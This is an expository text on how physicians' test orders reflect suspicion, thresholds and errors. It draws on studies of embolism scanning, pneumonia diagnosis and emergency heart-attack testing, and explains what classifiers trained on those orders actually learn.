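Physicians also shared some errors of judgment. They scanned 3.7% of patients with a history of prostate cancer and 3.8% of other patients, though scans of patients with that history were over 50% more likely to find an embolism. They gave too little weight to a recent hospital stay and too much to chronic lung disease, whose symptoms resemble those of an embolism. On average, their implied estimates of a patient's chance of a positive scan were off by 2.3 percentage points, a large error when the average threshold is 5.6%. An alternative explanation is that finding an embolism is worth less in some patients. The researchers considered this plausible for people with Alzheimer's disease but saw no obvious reason for it in most of the other conditions.

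### Radiologists and missed pneumonia

Other researchers give more weight to skill. Currie and Macleod (2018) found that doctors vary in how they use the same information about a patient, and that those whose decisions respond more to the patient's condition get better results. Abaluck and colleagues describe a natural experiment in which physicians from more prestigious training programmes achieved similar outcomes at 10–25% lower cost. The other physicians may have been more willing to order care of little value, or they may have needed more tests to reach the same conclusions.

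Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used missed cases to separate the two. They studied radiologists in the US Veterans Health Administration who decided from chest X-rays whether patients had pneumonia. The radiologists were deciding on a diagnosis rather than a test, but the trade-off is the same. The researchers counted a case as missed if the radiologist did not diagnose pneumonia and the patient was diagnosed with it soon afterwards.

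The method depends on patients reaching radiologists more or less at random within the same hospital and period. Each radiologist's patients then include the same share with pneumonia, S. If a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in a share D of all her patients and misses it in a share M, her position on the ROC plot is

- Share of pneumonia patients diagnosed: (S − M)/S
- Share of other patients diagnosed: (D − S + M)/(1 − S)

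In the invented example, S is 0.10 and D is 0.263 for both Marsh and Novak. M is 0.017 for Marsh and 0.046 for Novak, so the first formula gives 83% and 54%, as in the table. In real records S is unknown, so Chan, Gentzkow and Yu had to estimate it with a statistical model of how radiologists form and act on their impressions.

In one study, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more of it. If they had been equally skilled, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed less. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates. A less skilled radiologist may have good reason to diagnose pneumonia more often, because if missing it is much worse than a false alarm, someone who can't tell the cases apart should err on the side of diagnosis. Requiring her to use the same threshold as more skilled colleagues would then make her miss more cases.

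This result also weakens a common assumption in research on decision-makers, that a lenient decision-maker acts on everyone a strict one would, plus some others. Novak orders more tests than Lund but does not test some patients whom Lund would have tested. Methods that evaluate a classifier on the patients of lenient physicians often rely on the assumption.

The approach is harder to apply to test orders, because it works only if missed cases are discovered later and are equally likely to be discovered whichever physician the patient saw. Patients whose pneumonia gets worse usually come back, but Abaluck and colleagues cite an official estimate, based on autopsy reports, that about half of all pulmonary embolism cases are never diagnosed.

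### Tolerance of risk

Physicians' attitudes to risk could explain any differences in their thresholds for ordering tests. *The association between physician risk tolerance and imaging use in abdominal pain* (2009) covered 838 emergency patients, whose physicians completed questionnaires on willingness to take risks, stress from uncertainty and fear of malpractice suits. After adjustment for other differences, the quarter of physicians most willing to take risks ordered an abdominal CT scan for 35% of patients, and the rest for 50%. Neither stress from uncertainty nor fear of malpractice predicted imaging. *The effect of physician risk tolerance* (Pines, Isserman and colleagues, 2010) reported similar results for patients with chest pain. Only the risk-taking score was associated with the use of blood tests for heart damage and with the decision to admit the patient or scan the coronary arteries.

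But according to Health Imaging's *AIM*, Andruchow and colleagues expected physicians' risk tolerance and fear of malpractice to predict head scans in 7,905 visits by trauma patients, and found that neither did. Perhaps physicians have less freedom in deciding whether to scan head injuries, where a missed bleed can be fatal within hours.

Studies of tolerance for uncertainty, a related trait, also have mixed results. A 2024 study, *Is emergency doctors’ tolerance of clinical uncertainty on a novel measure*, reports that the largest share of the evidence links higher tolerance to fewer tests and admissions. *Why clinicians overtest* cites a study of 1,029 emergency physicians, more than half of whom had an implicit threshold for testing well below what the test's accuracy and the disease's risk of harm would justify. The paper attributes these low thresholds to discomfort with uncertainty.

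The abdominal pain result is still the most useful of these for judging a label. A 15-point gap in scanning between physicians with different personalities means that many patients with abdominal pain would have been labeled differently if another physician had been on duty. The result can't show whether the physicians agreed about how ill their patients were, because nobody asked them to estimate the probability of disease.

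### A recent case

The same physician may also order tests differently from one week to the next. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, examined whether physicians test for pulmonary embolism more often after diagnosing a case. The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge an event more likely if examples come easily to mind. The study covered 7,370 physicians and 416,720 visits for shortness of breath at 104 hospitals for US veterans. Ly compared how often each physician ordered a CT scan, a D-dimer test (a blood test for clotting), or both in the 60 days before and after such a diagnosis, so lasting differences between physicians could not affect the result.

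In the first ten days after the diagnosis, testing rose by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.34) from an average of 9.0%, an increase of about 15%. Ly found no significant change over the following 50 days. The physicians' patients did not measurably change in age, sex, ethnicity or recorded risk. Testing for embolism did not rise after a collapsed lung diagnosis, and thyroid tests and hand X-rays did not rise after an embolism diagnosis, so physicians seem to have been looking for embolisms in particular rather than testing more in general. Fear of lawsuits is an unlikely explanation, because patients can't sue these physicians personally for malpractice.

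The recent case may have raised the physicians' suspicion, as the name of the heuristic implies, or it may have made them less willing to risk missing an embolism even if their suspicion was unchanged. We can't tell which from their orders. Ly also couldn't tell whether the extra tests were excessive or corrected earlier undertesting. Researchers usually check this by comparing yield, the share of tests that find an embolism. But the period before the diagnosis contained no embolisms by definition, so yield was bound to rise afterwards.

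This effect matters much less to a developer than the differences between physicians, because only a small fraction of orders can have come in the ten days after an embolism. Embolisms made up 1.2% of the visits, and the average physician had 56.5 visits in the data, so physicians saw fewer than one embolism each on average.

### What pooling does to the label

Suppose three types of patient have a 1%, 3% or 10% risk of a disease. Physician A orders the test when the risk is 2% or more, and physician B when it is 5% or more. Both estimate every patient's risk correctly, and a rota assigns half the patients to each at random. Neither tests the patients with a 1% risk, only A tests those with a 3% risk, and both test those with a 10% risk.

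| Patient's risk | A orders | B orders | Pooled rate, A sees 50% | Pooled rate, A sees 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | No | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | Yes | No | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |

A classifier that learned these orders perfectly would give the middle type a score of 0.5, which is the share of patients of that type who see a physician willing to test at 3%. The patients' risk and the physicians' suspicion are both only 3%. If A takes on 80% of the patients, the score rises to 0.8 although no patient is any sicker.

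With many physicians and random assignment, the general rule is

P(T = 1 | suspicion = h) = share of physicians whose threshold is h or lower

with each physician weighted by the number of patients she sees. The score rises with suspicion, so it can still rank patients, but its scale depends on where the thresholds happen to lie. In the example, patients with risks of 2.1% and 4.9% would both score 0.5, and patients with risks of 4.9% and 5.1% would score 0.5 and 1.

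The estimates for pulmonary embolism show how uneven this scale could be. To calculate the costs of overtesting, Abaluck and colleagues assumed that most physicians have thresholds close to the 4% false-positive rate, with a long tail above it. Under that assumption, about 69% of physicians would scan a patient with a 5% chance of a positive result, 95% would scan one with a 10% chance, and 99% would scan one with a 20% chance. A classifier's score would rise by about 17 points as the chance increased from 4.5% to 5%, but by only four points as it increased from 10% to 20%. These figures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, which the data could not confirm.

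Differences in skill also distort the label. Suppose A and B both order at 2% or more, but B can't tell the first two types apart and mistakes half of each for the other. The pooled order rates become 25%, 75% and 100%. Some patients at 1% are now labeled "suspected", which is accurate because B did suspect them, but the score is now a worse guide to disease because it separates the first two types less well. The 75% rate for the middle type could also have come from two accurate physicians with different thresholds, if the one more willing to order saw three-quarters of the patients.

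Pooling orders from more physicians averages out their individual mistakes, but not the mistakes that most of them share. A classifier trained on the Medicare orders would have learned that a history of prostate cancer hardly affects the chance that a physician orders a scan. Although physicians did order scans this way, the pattern is a poor guide to who had an embolism.

### When physicians see different patients

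So far a rota has assigned patients at random, so a patient's characteristics don't predict which physician she will see. Suppose instead that A sees 80% of the younger patients and B sees 80% of the older ones, with the original thresholds of 2% and 5%. Among patients with a 3% risk, 80% of the younger ones and 20% of the older ones get the test. Age doesn't affect the risk or either physician's decision, but it now predicts the label because it predicts the physician.

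This can make the ranking wrong as well as the scale. An older patient with a 4% risk would score 0.2, while a younger one with a 3% risk would score 0.8. Deleting the physician's name from the data would not help, because the classifier gets the same information from the patient's age.

Some physicians see younger patients than others. In *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty*, 57.8% of the patients of physicians with a low tolerance for uncertainty were under 50, compared with 46.3% of the patients of those with a high tolerance. Before any adjustment, the physicians with low tolerance ordered fewer tests, although one would expect people who dislike uncertainty to order more. They ordered a complete blood count for 25.0% of their patients, while those with high tolerance ordered one for 34.7%. Age may explain some or all of this gap, since younger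 people generally need fewer routine blood tests. A classifier trained on these orders would learn a mixture of the patients' needs and the physicians' habits.

Many other entries in a record can indicate how readily a physician orders tests. These include where the patient lives, since thresholds for embolism scans were lower in regions with high medical spending, and which tests were ordered earlier. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, a 2026 review, cites research in which physicians who very often ordered unnecessary scans for back pain were also more likely to order unnecessary ones for headaches. If a patient keeps the same physician, an old back scan in the record can therefore raise the predicted chance of a head scan, even though it contains no information about the patient's head.

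Such traces make a classifier look better in testing as long as the same physicians treated the test patients, because knowing who is likely to be on duty helps to predict the order. At another hospital, the same age, address or earlier scan may point to a physician with a different threshold, or to no particular physician, and the predictions that relied on it will be wrong.

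## Test orders compared with patient outcomes: heart attack in the emergency department

Records of orders and results don't show whether physicians were right to leave the other patients untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) therefore followed emergency patients after their visits to check whether those without a test came to harm. Their study, *Diagnosing Physician Error* (published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022), concerns heart attack, defined as a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart muscle. Here Y = 1 for a patient with such a blockage.

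Physicians who suspect a blockage begin with two cheap tests. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through sensors on the skin, and a blood test measures troponin. Neither can confirm a blockage. Confirming one requires catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for the blockage on an X-ray. The cardiologist can open the blockage with a stent, a small metal tube, during the same procedure. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise or under a drug that makes it work harder, and go on to catheterisation only if the result is positive. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021, appendix) put the cost of a stress test at about $4,000, the cost of catheterisation at about $28,000, and the risk of stroke from catheterisation at 0.44%.

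The researchers set T = 1 if a patient had a stress test or a catheterisation within ten days of the visit. This measures tests performed rather than tests ordered, so a patient who refused a test counts as untested. ECGs and troponin tests do not count towards T. The study uses them separately, as signs of what the physician suspected.

### Misjudged risk and incentives to test

A cardiologist can't place a stent without first locating the blockage, so treating at once is not an option. Only the lower of Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds remains. In the symbols of their model, the study's rule is that a physician orders the test if

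h > (fC + R − ν) / (sB + fC)

As before, s is the test's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. R is the cost of the test, C is the cost of the treatment, and B is the benefit of treating a blockage, net of C. The new term, ν, is whatever the physician gains from ordering the test, such as a fee. The best rule for society has the same form, but sets ν = 0 and replaces h with the patient's real probability of a blockage, given x and z.

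With the values from the earlier worked example, the threshold without any private gain is 2.2%. A gain of 0.1 per test would halve it to 1.1%. Physicians would then needlessly test patients with a 1.5% risk, but they would still test everyone above 2.2%. A physician who misjudges risk can test too much or too little. She might test a patient whose real risk is 0.5% because she thinks it is 3%, and send home a patient whose real risk is 5% because she thinks it is 1%.

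Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore treat overtesting and undertesting in the same hospital as evidence of misjudged risk. Their argument depends on the assumption that ν is positive for everyone. If some physicians gained from testing while others avoided it because each order took up their time, the pooled records would contain both overtesting and undertesting even if every physician judged risk perfectly.

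### The hospital's records and the risk model

The data cover 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked US hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. The researchers left out patients aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as metastatic cancer or dementia, who might gain little from invasive treatment. They kept patients with every kind of complaint, because blockages can cause unusual symptoms. Of 1,069 patients whom the hospital treated for a blockage, 691 had arrived with chest pain as their main complaint and four with a foot or ankle problem.

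Physicians tested for a blockage in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers counted a test as positive if treatment followed, reasoning that a cardiologist would perform an emergency catheterisation only if she meant to treat any blockage she found.

They then trained a model on three-quarters of the patients to predict whether a test would be positive. The model used 16,405 variables available at the triage desk, including age, the main symptom, and two years of diagnoses, procedures and laboratory results. They withheld anything staff learned later in the visit, such as ECG findings, because only patients who had raised some concern would have it. All the main results come from the remaining quarter, which contained 61,965 visits and 1,784 tests.

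The researchers used the model only to pick out groups of patients whom physicians might have misjudged. They then checked these judgments against test results in tested patients and later heart problems in untested ones. An inaccurate model could cause them to miss a group that physicians had misjudged, but not to mistake a safe group for a risky one, because they measured risk by what happened to the patients.

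### Tests on low-risk patients

The researchers sorted the tested patients into five equal groups by predicted risk and estimated the cost of testing per year of life saved in each group. They then divided all patients using the same risk cut-offs and measured how often physicians tested patients in each group.

| Predicted risk | Tests that were positive | Cost per life-year | Patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
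| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

The tests cost an average of $89,714 per life-year, which would normally count as good value. But 62% of them cost more than $150,000 per life-year, a common limit for worthwhile care. Stress tests were the worst value, costing $465,476 per life-year even in the highest-risk fifth, according to the appendix.

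These costs depend on how well the treatment works. The researchers assumed that it reduces the harm from a blockage by 25%, and tried 20% and 30% as well. They also assumed that negative tests "have only costs", as Obermeyer puts it in *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*. Many physicians would object, since excluding a disease was the most common reason for diagnostic tests among the Dutch physicians whom Houben and colleagues surveyed. A negative test can let a doctor send a patient home safely or look for another cause.

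A physician may have been seriously worried about a patient in the lowest fifth, so the low yields do not show that physicians ordered these tests without suspecting a blockage.

### What the model could not see

Physicians left more than six in ten patients in the highest-risk fifth untested. This group made up about 1.5% of all visits. The physicians may have been right not to test these patients, because they could examine them, hear them describe their pain and read their ECGs. *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care* (Baicker and Obermeyer, 2022) gives the example of a high-risk patient with a bruise on the chest that explains the pain.

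Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that tests on the high-risk untested patients would have found 2,738 more blockages. Physicians had found 266 in the same quarter of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought it implausible that physicians had missed about ten times as many blockages as they found, and concluded that the model was overestimating the risk of untested patients. It had been trained on patients whom physicians chose to test, often because of warning signs in z that were missing from the model's data. Untested patients with the same x were less likely to have had those signs.

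The researchers checked this with the ECGs, which 29% of patients had during the visit. Patients with ST elevation, a warning sign in which a segment of the trace is raised, were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be tested than others at the same predicted risk, and their tests were 24.7 points more likely to be positive. So physicians had useful information that the model lacked, and they were acting on it. The researchers then built a second model that also received the full ECG waveform. Its risk estimate was lower than the first model's for 97.5% of these patients, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

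The waveform may not fully explain the second model's lower estimates. According to the appendix, that model was also trained on adverse events among untested patients as a main outcome, and it received a variable recording whether each patient had been tested. Either change could have lowered its estimates. The ST-elevation result is cleaner evidence of private information, which the implausible tenfold shortfall also suggests.

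### What happened to untested patients

Because the predictions were unreliable for untested patients, the researchers counted adverse events in the 30 days after each visit. These were a later diagnosis of heart attack confirmed by raised troponin, a cardiac arrest or dangerous heart rhythm, and death from any cause. The researchers left out untested patients whose physician had recorded heart damage or whose troponin was raised during the visit, assuming that the physician knew of the danger and had a reason not to order further tests.

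Among all the remaining untested patients, 1.1% had an adverse event. The rate was 15.6% in the highest-risk tenth and 6.8% in the next tenth, again using cut-offs from the tested patients. The highest-risk group contained only 0.15% of untested patients, or roughly 90 people, with about 14 events. The combined rate for the two groups, 8.3%, is more reliable because it is based on about 45 events.

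Clinical rules for deciding whom to test set 2% as the highest acceptable rate of such events within 30 days among untested patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that physicians accept this limit, and so would not knowingly leave a group far above it untested. They do not argue that the limit is right. Under the study's own standard of $150,000 per life-year, the limit would be at least 3.4%, which the two highest-risk tenths also exceed.

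The true rates could be higher, because the researchers could see non-fatal events only if patients returned to the same health system, and another large hospital was two blocks away. But some of the events may have been unrelated to a missed blockage. In a related sample that included tested patients, 3.1% of the highest-risk fifth died in the first 30 days and another 4.6% in the following eleven months. Missed heart attacks could explain why deaths were concentrated soon after the visit, but so could pneumonia or any other acute illness that brings people to an emergency department.

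### Reading suspicion from a missing ECG

High event rates show that these patients were in danger, but not that their physicians overlooked it. A physician might have suspected a blockage but not ordered a test because the patient was too frail for catheterisation. This explanation is less likely because the researchers excluded patients with known serious illness, and the high-risk untested patients were about the same age as the tested patients (58.5 years on average, compared with 57.8). Still, a physician can see frailty that the records don't show.

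To address this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the two cheap tests, the ECG and the troponin test, to tell which patients the physician had suspected of having a blockage. Both tests take little time and do no harm, and they are useful even for a patient who can't have a stent, because they help the physician choose drugs and decide how closely to monitor him. The researchers reasoned that a physician with even a slight suspicion would order them, so if a patient had no ECG, nobody had suspected a blockage. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer, 2023) states the idea as "Low-cost screening tests proxy for suspicion".

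This use of orders avoids the main weakness of treating T = 1 as a sign of suspicion. Physicians order ECGs for many reasons, so an order is weak evidence of suspicion, but they rarely skip one when they are worried about the heart. Suppose a physician suspects a blockage in 100 of 1,000 patients and orders an ECG for 98 of them. She also orders one for 200 of the other 900, perhaps because they fainted or are about to have surgery. She then suspected a blockage in only about a third of the patients with an ECG, and in two (0.3%) of the 702 without one. A missing order is good evidence that the physician did not suspect a blockage as long as suspected patients almost always get an ECG, even if many other patients do too.

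The threshold model explains why test orders work as a label for suspicion with an ECG but not with a catheterisation. The burden of an ECG, R, is close to zero, so very little suspicion is needed to justify one. Frailty hardly changes that threshold, because the result still affects the patient's care. When a physician doesn't order a catheterisation, the reason could be low suspicion, the patient's frailty or the physician's caution. Most diagnostic tests fall between these two.

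In the highest-risk quarter, 19.1% of patients had neither a test for a blockage nor an ECG, and 4.3% of these patients had an adverse event. If the unsuspected group is instead defined as patients without a troponin test, it includes 41.2% of the quarter, and 6.6% of the group had an adverse event. Both rates are below the 7.5% for all untested patients in the quarter, so physicians had been suspicious about some of the patients in danger. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that both rates are still significantly above the 2% threshold.

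Every patient who had a stress test or catheterisation also had an ECG, but 21% of them had no troponin test during the visit, although a physician had suspected a blockage strongly enough to investigate it. The lack of a troponin test is therefore a much less reliable sign that nobody was worried than the lack of an ECG.

The ECG result uses the better proxy but is based on very few patients. The appendix gives figures for the highest-risk fifth of patients rather than the highest-risk quarter. In that fifth, the event rate among patients with no ECG was 4.2%, with a standard error of 1.9 points, which is about what five events among 110 patients would give. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 7.9% and so includes the 2% threshold. Among patients with no troponin test, the rate was 6.3%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, which is clearly above 2%.

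An ECG can also be missing from the record for reasons unrelated to suspicion. The patient may have left early, or an ambulance crew may have done one that the hospital never stored. Such cases are probably uncommon, but even a handful could matter because there are so few events.

The researchers call their result a lower bound on undertesting because the filter removes too many people. Dropping everyone with an ECG removes the frail patients whom physicians knowingly left untested, as intended, but it also removes patients who had an ECG for an unrelated reason and whose blockage nobody suspected. In the invented example, any missed heart attack among the 200 patients with routine ECGs would be left out of the count. The bound applies to the number of undertested patients, and it holds only if a missing ECG or troponin test means that the physician had no suspicion.

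The researchers also ran a check that did not use the cheap tests. They removed patients whom the hospital had admitted without a firm diagnosis, for example with "chest pain" as the recorded reason, because their physicians might still have been worried about a blockage. The adverse event rate in the two highest-risk tenths barely changed, from 8.3% to 8.4%.

### Patients who arrived on high-testing shifts

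None of this shows that testing the overlooked patients would have helped them. Ideally, researchers would find out by assigning tests at random. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead used differences in testing between triage shifts. For example, one triage nurse may tell the physician that a patient is sweating, while another may assume the weather is the cause.

For each patient, the researchers calculated the share of other patients on the same shift who had a test. They asked whether people who happened to arrive on high-testing shifts did better over the next year than similar people who arrived at the same hour and day of the week on low-testing shifts. The sample was 123,289 first visits.

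On average, patients seen on high-testing shifts did no better than those seen on low-testing shifts. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, fewer of those seen on high-testing shifts died within a year. The working paper gives the reduction between the lowest- and highest-testing shifts as 2.5 percentage points (32%) in its introduction and 2.6 points (34%) in its results section. The difference is minor, and both versions fit the group's one-year mortality of 7.7%.

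The statistical uncertainty matters more, because the estimate of how much the effect of testing grows with predicted risk is only about twice its standard error. The true benefit could therefore be much smaller. The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. By one estimate, physicians tested 5.8% of the highest-risk patients on the quarter of shifts with the least testing, and 32.3% on the quarter with the most. If the mortality figures refer to roughly the same shifts, 26.5 extra tests per 100 patients prevented about 2.5 deaths, or one death for every 11 tests. The study's cost calculations imply one for every 47, because 43% of tests in this group were positive, and the calculations assume that a fifth of blockages are fatal and that treatment prevents a quarter of the harm.

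Overlooked patients may well benefit more than the cost calculations assume, because the trials behind those calculations compared prompt stenting with close observation and drugs, and a patient with a missed heart attack gets none of these. But chance could have exaggerated the effect, and so could other benefits of arriving when an attentive team was on duty. The researchers reply that better care in general should also have helped lower-risk patients, and they found no such benefit. Patients on high- and low-testing shifts were also similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease.

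The shift data also help answer the objection that a mix of eager and reluctant physicians could produce both kinds of error. Physicians on low-testing shifts tested the lowest-risk patients 87% less than those on high-testing shifts did, and the highest-risk patients 82% less. If they had judged risk accurately and only applied a higher threshold, they should have cut tests mainly for low-risk patients. The appendix reports a similar pattern among Medicare patients who arrived on a Friday or Saturday, just before a day when many hospitals left their testing facilities unstaffed. Testing fell by 18.1% in the lowest-risk fifth and by 19.7% in the highest-risk tenth. Physicians who cut back relied on their own estimates of risk, which were only loosely related to the model's.

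It is much clearer that physicians undertest high-risk patients than how many more they should test. If testing benefits only the highest-risk fifth of patients, testing that group at the rate of the highest-testing shifts would increase the hospital's total number of tests by 15.6%. If testing also helps everyone for whom it looks cost-effective, the increase would be 99.5%. Even the larger figure doesn't assume that every high-risk patient is tested. Baicker and Obermeyer say they can't recommend that, because no shift tested more than about a third of these patients and nobody knows what would happen at higher rates. Combining the smaller increase with cutting the poor-value tests would reduce the total by 47%.

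### What physicians overlooked

To see how physicians went wrong, Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained risk models on test results, limiting each to a certain number of variables. They then checked how well each model predicted the results and the physicians' decisions to test. The model with 224 variables predicted results best, while the one with 49 predicted decisions best. The additional information in the larger model helped predict who had a blockage but had no detectable relation to whom physicians tested.

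The researchers interpret this as bounded rationality, meaning that physicians can track only limited information, so they use too simple a picture of risk. The physicians gave roughly the right weight to most of the 49 variables. A similar comparison in Medicare data gave 21 variables for decisions and 299 for results.

Among models trained to predict test results, the 49-variable model best predicted physicians' decisions, but this does not show that physicians consider 49 variables. A model trained directly on their decisions might use many more. The 49-variable model also explained just 11% of the variation in who had a test. For test results, the extra variables raised the share explained from 21.8% to 22.7%, a small gain for so much more complexity.

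Chest pain was the clearest exception to the physicians' generally sensible weighting. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk, but their tests were only 2.8 points more likely to be positive. Physicians also gave too much weight to other typical heart attack symptoms, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that chest pain stands out and matches the textbook picture of a heart attack so well that it brings the diagnosis to mind.

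Selective testing may make this bias look larger than it is. Patients who were tested without having chest pain probably had some other warning sign that isn't in the records. Their tests could be positive nearly as often as those of chest pain patients, even if chest pain is an excellent guide among all emergency department patients. The researchers describe their evidence on the psychology of these errors as suggestive.

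If the bias is real, a classifier trained on this hospital's orders would give lower scores to patients with less typical complaints, who made up 35% of those treated for a blockage.

Two imperfect judges of risk will also disagree about some patients even if neither is biased. In the appendix, two models are trained on separate halves of the training data, and one is used in place of the physicians to select the same number of patients for testing. The other model rated these patients high-risk much more often than the patients the physicians chose. Noise in the model alone therefore can't account for the disagreement, although two models trained on the same variables would also lack the same information about patients.

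### Medicare data and later trials

Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated the main analyses on 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients across the US. By the same cost standard, 52.6% of tests were not worthwhile, and the researchers estimated that testing the undertested patients would add at least 17.9% to the current number of tests. The Medicare data support the finding of overtesting better than that of undertesting. Insurance claims do not include troponin results, and the researchers could not see who had received an ECG or a troponin test, so they could not separate overlooked patients from those whom physicians knowingly left untested. The working paper also gives an adverse event rate of 5.3% for all untested patients, which is puzzling because its figures for the highest-risk ones, 3.8% with a diagnosed event and another 1.5% who died, add up to the same number.

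*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, a 2025 Medicare study, worked backwards from emergency hospitalisations for ten dangerous conditions, looking for emergency department visits in the previous nine days at which staff might have missed the problem. The estimated rate of potential error was 3.2%. The rate of harm could still be much higher in a small high-risk group, and the estimate excludes patients who died at home after a missed heart attack. According to the study, aiming for perfect diagnosis can also do harm through unnecessary testing.

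A randomised trial would be the best test of whether a risk model can find overlooked patients and help them. One large trial of AI in this field involved a different tool and a different problem. Researchers randomised 12 emergency departments in South Australia, with about 3,000 patients in all, to use an AI tool or provide standard care (American College of Cardiology, 2024). The tool did not improve heart-related outcomes over six months, though according to the European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024), it improved drug treatment and the choice of patients for coronary angiography, the imaging done during catheterisation. All of these patients already had a raised troponin level, so a physician had suspected a heart problem in each of them.

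In 2022, Baicker and Obermeyer wrote that a randomised trial of their algorithm was under way. The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) has since described a planned trial called HEARTSPOT, which will build a previously developed model into emergency care and measure its effect on decisions and health. According to the grant record, NIH's *Project 1* (2024), the grant runs to August 2029 and the trial will focus particularly on patients with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The original study excluded patients with dementia, so it didn't test how well the model identifies overlooked heart attacks among them.

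## Classifiers trained to predict the order

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained their risk model on test results so that they could judge physicians' decisions. Many developers instead use the test order, T, as the label, because they want software that orders or suggests tests as a physician would.

### What the score means

Developers usually train such classifiers by minimising log loss, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. For a patient with a score of p, the penalty is −log p if a physician ordered the test and −log(1 − p) if nobody did. Suppose physicians tested a share q of the patients who have the same recorded information, x. The classifier can't tell these patients apart, so it gives them all the same score, and their average penalty is

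L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the penalty is smallest at p = q. If physicians tested 30 of 100 such patients, the average penalty (with natural logarithms) is 0.76 at a score of 0.1, 0.61 at 0.3 and 0.69 at 0.5. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training pushes the score towards

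score(x) = P(T = 1 | x)

A classifier trained to predict the order estimates the share of patients with the same recorded information whom the physicians in the training data tested. If physicians tested 30 of 100 patients with identical records because those 30 looked pale, and the records don't mention paleness, all 100 get a score of 0.3 even though the physicians had a reason to treat them differently. A low AUROC can therefore mean that training missed a pattern, or that nobody could have predicted the orders from the record.

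### When the score ranks patients correctly

If patients reach physicians at random and only suspicion and thresholds affect ordering, the chance of an order at suspicion h is F(h), the share of physicians whose threshold is h or lower. Patients with the same x can arouse different levels of suspicion, so the score averages over them:

P(T = 1 | x) = average of F(h) among patients with information x

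This average can rank groups of patients in a different order than their average suspicion does. Suppose every physician orders the test when suspicion is 5% or more. In one group, suspicion is 4% for every patient. In another, it is 20% for one patient in ten and 1% for the rest, an average of 2.9%. Physicians test nobody in the first group and 10% of the second, so the classifier ranks the second group higher even though its average suspicion is lower. The problem shrinks when thresholds vary. If they were spread evenly between 0% and 20%, physicians would test 20% of the first group and 14.5% of the second, which matches the order of average suspicion.

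The ranking also fails if physicians treat the most obvious cases without testing, or if some patients tend to see physicians who test more readily, as when age predicted which of two physicians was on duty. Ranking patients by their real risk also requires physicians' suspicion to rise with that risk. Suspicion did not rise with risk for patients with a history of prostate cancer, who were more likely to have an embolism but whom physicians scanned for it no more often than others.

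### Why a copy can beat the original

A physician may judge the same case differently when she is tired. A classifier always gives the same case the same answer, so it might copy her reasoning without her lapses. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. The patients had all already been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis.

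For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. He then compared how well the formulas' predictions and the psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
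| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 | 0.35 |
| Model of the average rating | 0.33 |
| Simple formula combining five of the scores | 0.44 |

The model's gain over the typical psychologist is small because copying has a cost as well as a benefit. In Goldberg's equation, the correlation of the model with the diagnosis is G × Rₑ. Rₑ is the correlation that the best linear formula achieves, here 0.46, and G is the correlation between that formula's predictions and those of the psychologist's model, here 0.68. Their product is 0.31. The psychologist's own correlation is

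G × Rₑ × Rₛ + a non-linear part

Rₛ, which measures how closely the linear model reproduces the ratings, was 0.77 for the typical psychologist, so inconsistency subtracted about 0.07. The non-linear part, which reflects insights the linear model can't capture, added back about 0.05. Averaging the 29 ratings had already removed much of the inconsistency (Rₛ rose to 0.89), so replacing the average with a linear model removed more insight than inconsistency.

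Later studies broadly support the result. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that models of judges were more accurate overall than the judges themselves, with no clear evidence that the advantage differed between medicine, business and education. In one medical study they list, models improved on nine nuclear medicine physicians' estimates of coronary artery disease by 0.07. In another, models of 40 general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant did worse than the practitioners by 0.05.

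Goldberg's comparison favored the models more than one in a hospital would, because his psychologists and their models had the same 11 scores. A physician can also examine the patient, and a classifier trained on her orders lacks whatever she learned from the exam.

### Errors that averaging keeps

Suppose each physician's estimate of a risk has an independent error with a standard deviation of five percentage points, plus a three-point error that all physicians share. Averaging 25 estimates reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to one point (5/√25), but the shared error stays at three points however many physicians contribute.

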